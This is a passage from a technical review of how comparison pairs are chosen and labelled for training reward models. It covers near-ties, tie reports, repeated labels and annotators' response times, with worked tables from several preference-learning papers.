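The two best methods, the paper's own and last-layer sampling, did not beat random pairs when they used the disagreement or entropy rule. The paper ranks information gain first overall, disagreement second and entropy third, which is also the order of how well the rules avoid known ties. The disagreement rule here counts votes, so it can select known ties for labeling, as the entropy rule can. Since the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, excess noise can't explain why these two rules did poorly.

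The paper also tested the methods on labels from crowdworkers, and none fitted them well. It attributes this to annotators having different preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent. Near-ties are another, simpler possible cause. On pairs with a margin of 0.5, even the true reward function would average a log-likelihood of −0.66 per label, against −0.69 for guessing. Every method would therefore score low on a dataset with many near-ties, whatever the annotators' preferences.

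### Rules that favour wider gaps

Rules that move away from near-ties in different ways have also done well. The mildest is Shen and colleagues' Active Reward Modeling, which applies the D-optimal score to the last layer of a reward model. They argue that a good set of comparisons should cover the feature space and have moderate differences in reward. The score favours moderate margins for the same reason as in the homework example, where information peaks at a margin of 2.4. With existing reward models supplying the labels instead of human annotators, the method beat other selection rules on several language models. It did even better when it could pair answers to different prompts, which widens the choice of feature differences.

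*ActiveUltraFeedback* goes further with a rule called DeltaUCB, which picks the pair of answers whose quality gap could plausibly be largest. For a pair with a confidence interval of m̂ ± D, the largest plausible gap is

D + |m̂|.

Both this rule and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule like wide intervals, and their scores differ only in the sign of the second term. On the four pairs compared earlier, with D = 2s, this reverses the ranking at the top:

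| Pair | m̂ | s | Greedy rule, D − \|m̂\| | Largest plausible gap, D + \|m̂\| | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| B | 0 | 2 | **4** | 4 | **0.33** |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.10 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | **8** | 0.11 |

The wide-gap rule picks D, whose label adds a third as much information about the reward as B's would. But the method is meant to build datasets for fine-tuning language models, and it relies on earlier evidence that pairs with large quality gaps train them well. A language model supplied the labels, so the results can't show human errors on close pairs, although an AI judge may make its own errors on them.

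#### Clips that people can tell apart

For robots, the argument for wide gaps rests more directly on human error. In Mu and colleagues' method, the robot first practises distinct behaviours, called skills, without any labels. A teacher then compares pairs of skills, chosen by the score that combines disagreement with the difference in estimated return. Mu and colleagues tested the method with the scripted teacher that labels close pairs at random.

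That teacher could tell apart 24–36% of the pairs picked by model disagreement and 29–48% of the pairs picked by the paper's own rule, so most labels were random in both cases. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same tasks, the rule produced about 1.2 to 1.3 times as many usable labels from the same number of queries. These figures measure how well the rule avoids close pairs, but they don't show whether real annotators guess on such pairs.

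Mu and colleagues' method also did better than its competitors with a teacher that never errs, and cleaner labels can't explain that gain. A perfect teacher is the best case for seeking near-ties, because one label shows which option is better, however small the margin. In the robot-speed example, four error-free answers to halving questions would narrow the range of possible preferred speeds from 10 metres per second to about 0.6. The gain may come from the practised skills, which give the robot more varied behaviour to compare, rather than from the selection rule.

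Two other methods from 2025 choose clips by how different they look. *CLARIFY* trains a map of robot clips in which clips that annotators clearly distinguished lie far apart, and then asks about pairs that are far apart on it. It beat earlier methods both with scripted teachers that fail on close pairs and with human labels. *SENIOR* selects pairs that show obvious movement in different directions, which makes them easy to compare. It also rewards the robot for exploring rarely visited states that seem preferred. In simulated tasks with labels from a scripted teacher, it learned faster than five other methods. Because the two parts work together, that comparison alone doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

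A rule like SENIOR's would accept a near-tie between a robot walking left and one walking right, but reject two nearly identical clips. SENIOR's success is therefore evidence against querying similar pairs, but not necessarily against querying near-ties.

### Why wider gaps might help

#### Cleaner labels

If pairs with wide gaps help because people label them more reliably, their advantage should vanish when labels have no errors and grow with excess noise near ties. Mu and colleagues found a gain even with a perfect teacher, which suggests that reliability isn't the full explanation. The human results for *CLARIFY* fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well, because clips that lie far apart also have larger feature differences.

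#### Better coverage

Pairs with wide margins tend to have large feature differences, so a rule that selects wide-margin pairs may succeed because it avoids similar responses. Zhao and Jun's simulated pool shows how much avoiding similar pairs can matter, and Shen and colleagues' gain from mixing prompts is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, a near-tie between very different responses would be at least as useful to label as a wide-margin pair.

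The spreading rule in B-Pref picked pairs that differed from one another without making the two clips within a pair any more different, so its failure is not good evidence against coverage. The rule joined the states of both clips into one long list and picked pairs whose lists were far apart. By this measure, a pair of almost identical clips of a robot falling is far from a pair of almost identical clips of a robot standing, so the rule could pick both pairs even though their labels teach little.

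#### A different goal

A chatbot or robot doesn't need a reward model that orders every pair correctly. When labels train a language model directly, as in direct preference optimisation, each one pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. What matters at the start of training is how much better the chosen response is on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

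m(2σ(m) − 1),

because annotators sometimes choose the worse response. It rises with the margin, while the information about the reward falls:

| Margin m | Weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | Average reward advantage of the chosen response | Same, with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.86 | 3.08 |

By this measure, a pair at a margin of 4 is about 30 times as useful as one at 0.5, even if annotators label both exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Flipping 10% of labels reduces the advantage by 20% at every margin, but it reduces the information at a margin of 4 by 89%. The results of *ActiveUltraFeedback* can therefore be right about fine-tuning without being evidence about label quality.

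This explanation can't fully account for the robot results, since the near-tie-seeking rules in B-Pref also did best when the measure was the robot's return. A better reward model may not lead to a better policy either. In the subspace-inference experiments, policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares rules that seek near-ties with rules that avoid them on the same pool of pairs with repeated human labels. Such a study could select pairs using both kinds of rule and random selection, then have several people label each selected pair. It would have to match feature differences across the rules, for example by including near-ties between very different responses. Otherwise a rule could do better just by avoiding pairs of similar responses.

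The researchers could then train each reward model twice, once on the human labels and once on simulated labels for the same pairs. The simulated labels would follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a scale estimated from people's choices on clear pairs and margins from a separate source. If wide-gap pairs produce better reward models only with human labels, the likely cause is excess noise or bias near ties. If they do so with both kinds of labels, the cause is coverage or the goal of training.

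Two outcome measures would separate those last two: accuracy on held-out human choices, reported by margin, and the quality of a model trained on the labels, as judged by people. A rule that improves the trained model but not the accuracy serves a goal other than predicting human choices.

The accuracy test would need a large set of held-out pairs. Suppose two reward models rank 10% of test pairs differently, and one of them matches the human choice on 55% of those. Its overall accuracy is then one percentage point higher than the other's. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 800 pairs that the models rank differently, which means about 8,000 test pairs in total. At the $0.10 to $0.70 a pair that the Skywork team estimated, labeling each test pair once would cost between $800 and $5,600.

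## Ties, repeated labels and response times

A team can keep near-tie pairs and collect more information than a forced choice provides. Annotators could report a tie, several people could label the same pair, or the labelling program could record how strong each person's preference was and how quickly they chose.

### Letting annotators report a tie

In one pair from Anthropic's public dataset, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user had in mind, the other asked what kind of program, and the annotator had to pick a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites an average margin of 0.0027 for this pair across ten reward models trained on the dataset.

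Liu and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a threshold c, which is zero or more:

- The first response wins with probability σ(m − c).
- The second wins with probability σ(−m − c).
- Otherwise the annotator reports a tie.

With c = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The model can be read as saying that a person senses the difference as m plus a random error, and reports a tie when the total lies within c of zero. With c = 1.1, people would report a tie on 50% of pairs at a margin of 0, 25% at a margin of 2 and 5% at a margin of 4.

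A tie report is therefore about 11 times as likely at a margin of 0 as at a margin of 4. If the labeller must pick a winner on a true tie, however, the resulting label is about twice as likely at a margin of 4 in favour of the chosen response as at a margin of 0. In this model the probability of a tie report is also proportional to the product of the two winning probabilities, so one honest "equal" counts exactly as much as two votes, one for each response.

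How much it helps to let people call a pair equal depends on how they choose when they can't. Liu and colleagues assume that people choose at random on the pairs they would have called equal. People might instead follow a faint preference, and their forced choices would then follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the value of a label in each case, with c = 1.1.

| Margin m | Forced choice, coin flips on "equal" pairs | Forced choice, faint preferences | Tie option |
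|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.049 |

Letting annotators report a tie doubles the value of a label on an exact tie if they would otherwise choose at random. If they have faint preferences, it adds only about 12%, because a tie report hides which way the person leaned. Annotators who need a stronger preference before choosing a side hide more. Once they call more than about 62% of exact ties equal, the tie option gives less information on those pairs than forced choices based on faint preferences would.

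Annotators can also press "equal" to save effort. Suppose they do so on 20% of pairs, regardless of the margin, and the model keeps c at 1.1. The fitted margin then falls from 4 to about 2.3 for a clear pair, and from 0.5 to about 0.38 for a close one. Margins shrink most for clear pairs, as they do when labels flip at a constant rate.

The evidence on overuse of ties comes from AI labellers. Liu and colleagues asked two language models to mark the ties among Anthropic's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the two applied very different thresholds. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model with and without the tie model, and whichever labeller had not marked the ties judged the answers. The version with ties won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. It did slightly worse when Qwen2 supplied the labels, which the researchers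 attribute to Qwen2's looser standard. It won most clearly when the data held only ties, which is the least surprising result because the ordinary method can learn only arbitrary preferences from such data.

Most existing datasets don't record ties. If annotators picked at random when responses were tied, the Bradley–Terry model fits margins that are too small. With c = 1.1, it fits a true margin of 0.5 as 0.38 and a true margin of 4 as 3.5. Liu and colleagues subtract this error during training, which raised a very small language model's accuracy on held-out human choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. Deleting the ties from a dataset that does record them makes the fitted margins too large, so a true margin of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

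Tie labels also work without a separate reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trains the language model directly on wins and ties. A win widens the implied margin between the two responses, and a tie pulls it towards zero.

Labelers need a "cannot tell" button separate from "equal". A reader without medical training may be unable to choose between two medical answers that a doctor would place at a margin of 4. Recording that response as "equal" adds a vote for the worse answer. Discarding it loses one label, and the pair can go to someone else. Neither button adds reading time. Lee and colleagues found that a four-legged robot learned better when a scripted teacher reported ties or skipped pairs than when it made perfect forced choices.

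### Several labels on one pair

Collecting five people's labels on one pair takes as much reading time as collecting one label on each of five new pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two options are equally informative if the new pairs have the same feature difference and margin as the repeated pair, because n labels on one pair provide n times as much information as one label.

That changes if each pair has an error of its own that lasts from one annotator to the next. One answer might contain a joke that readers enjoy and the features miss. Everyone who labels the pair sees the same joke, so its effect remains however many labels the pair gets. Let v be the variance of these errors across pairs, on the same scale as the margin. Near a tie, n labels determine the pair's log-odds with variance 4/n, and the lasting error adds v. The information in the n labels is then about

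1 / (4/n + v).

| Variance of the lasting error, v | Five labels on one pair | One label on each of five pairs | Unlimited labels on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1 |

With v = 1, one label on each of five pairs is worth as much as any number of labels on a single pair. The formula is approximate, but an exact calculation for this row puts the two options in the same order, with 0.50 for the repeated labels and 0.85 for the spread ones. Labeling new pairs can also add variation in other features, which relabeling the same pair cannot.

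Repeated labels are still worth paying for to measure the noise itself. With one label per pair, near-ties with a lasting error (v = 1) look the same as near-ties with no lasting error and a scale of β = 0.83. Labelling each pair twice, with different people, distinguishes the two cases. On pairs whose features place them at an exact tie, the two people agree 50% of the time if v = 0 and 59% if v = 1. Detecting this difference takes about 260 pairs labelled twice, which would cost between roughly $50 and $360 at the Skywork team's estimated prices. The margins have to come from a separate source, because a wrong estimate of the margin raises agreement in the same way as a lasting error.

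### How quickly people choose

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers evidence over time until there is enough to decide:

1. The running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the margin, with random jitter on the way.
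2. The person stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower barrier, and the barrier decides which response wins.

With barriers at ½ and −½, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the first response wins with probability σ(m), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The average deliberation time is

tanh(m/2) / (2m),

which approaches ¼ at a tie. The unit of time is arbitrary. For this process, the average deliberation time is also the information that a choice and its timing carry together about the margin.

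| Margin m | Deliberation time, as a share of the time on a tie | Value of the choice alone | Value of the choice and its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.018 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.002 | 0.083 |

Recording response times adds no information on an exact tie, but it makes a label at a margin of 4 almost seven times as informative. About two such labels then provide as much information as one label on a tie, instead of 14. On the homework pairs, which differ in a single feature, the information keeps growing as the gap widens instead of peaking at a margin of 2.4. There is therefore much less reason to select near-ties when response times are recorded.

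#### Simulated choices and times

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the average choice for each pair, coded +1 or −1, by the average deliberation time. This ratio is proportional to the margin, so they fit θ to the ratios by ordinary linear regression. They aim to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of the person's time.

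The researchers tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. One covers 42 people choosing between gambles over food, and another covers 31 people comparing snacks with a reference snack. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and simulated new answers from it. Adding response times reduced the chance of picking the wrong favourite in all three. Because the simulated answers come from the model, this result shows how much response times help if the model is right.

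The experiment also compared two designs that used choices alone, and the one that gives extra weight to near-ties did worse than the one that ignores margins. Li and colleagues give two reasons: people take longer over near-ties, and a learner that does not yet know θ cannot reliably find them. The first reason looks weak for feature differences of the same length. In the table, a tie takes 1.3 times as long as a pair at a margin of 2, but the choice gives 2.4 times as much information. Poor early estimates probably matter more, since the near-tie design did better at moderate margins in a separate simulation that gave it the true θ and ignored response times.

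The ratio requires averages over repeated answers to the same pair, which large labelling projects rarely collect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this by first estimating how long each pair should take and then using a training loss that is insensitive to small errors in that estimate. They prove that the error in θ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are included. The growth is exponential with choices alone because larger rewards turn most pairs into clear ones. Their largest test used about 500,000 images from a public dataset, with true rewards supplied by an existing reward model and choices and times simulated by the drift-diffusion model.

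Response times could also help when readers disagree. In the earlier group, where 70% of readers have a margin of +1 and 30% have a margin of −4, the drift-diffusion model predicts that the −4 readers deliberate about half as long as the others. Quick votes for the second response therefore reveal the minority's strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method for recovering the average preference from response times and anonymous labels.

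#### Recorded times and stated strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times as a signal of preference strength, using labels from real annotators. It assumes that a faster answer from the same annotator usually means a stronger preference, which is a weaker assumption than the drift-diffusion model makes. The method sorts each annotator's pairs by response time and trains the reward model to give the faster ones wider margins. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data.

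On MultiPref, the researchers ran the same method with three signals of strength and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data. They scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Result against the Bradley–Terry model | Extra cost for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No useful signal | None |
| Annotator's own rating, slight or clear | +0.6 points, not statistically significant | One more answer per pair |
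| Agreement among four annotators | +3.0 points | Three more labels per pair |

MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge the responses in several categories and write justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured how long the annotators took to choose. The self-reported strength ratings were noisy, and the method could use them only to compare a slight preference with a clear one.

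Agreement was the best signal but needed the most labels, at four per pair. With it, the method reached the Bradley–Terry model's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. The experiment did not test whether spreading the same labels over new pairs would have done better. By the arithmetic above it would, unless pairs have almost no lasting errors of their own or measuring agreement is itself worth the extra labels.

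Ratings of single items are a cheaper supplement. When Zhao and colleagues left out the ratings that anchor their 1-to-5 scale for paintings, the average gap between their two ways of scoring the comparisons grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points. Ratings of a few items on which the experts agreed were enough to anchor the scale.

Careless annotators are a particular risk when response times are used. Suppose a hurried annotator settles for half as much evidence, which halves both barriers. The choices then follow σ(m/2), and a fit to the choices alone estimates this person's margins at half their true size. A fit to both choices and times that assumes everyone has the same barriers estimates them at twice their true size, because it attributes the fast responses to strong preferences. Comparing times only within one annotator, as *ResponseRank* does, removes this error as long as the annotator's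 pace stays steady.

Response times are also harder to use with text because they include reading time. The people in the food-gamble data would deliberate for about two seconds on average over a tie, while the Skywork annotators spent up to five minutes on a pair of responses. If deliberation over text also takes only seconds, differences in the length and difficulty of the responses will obscure it. Robot clips suit the method better because clips of equal length take equally long to watch.
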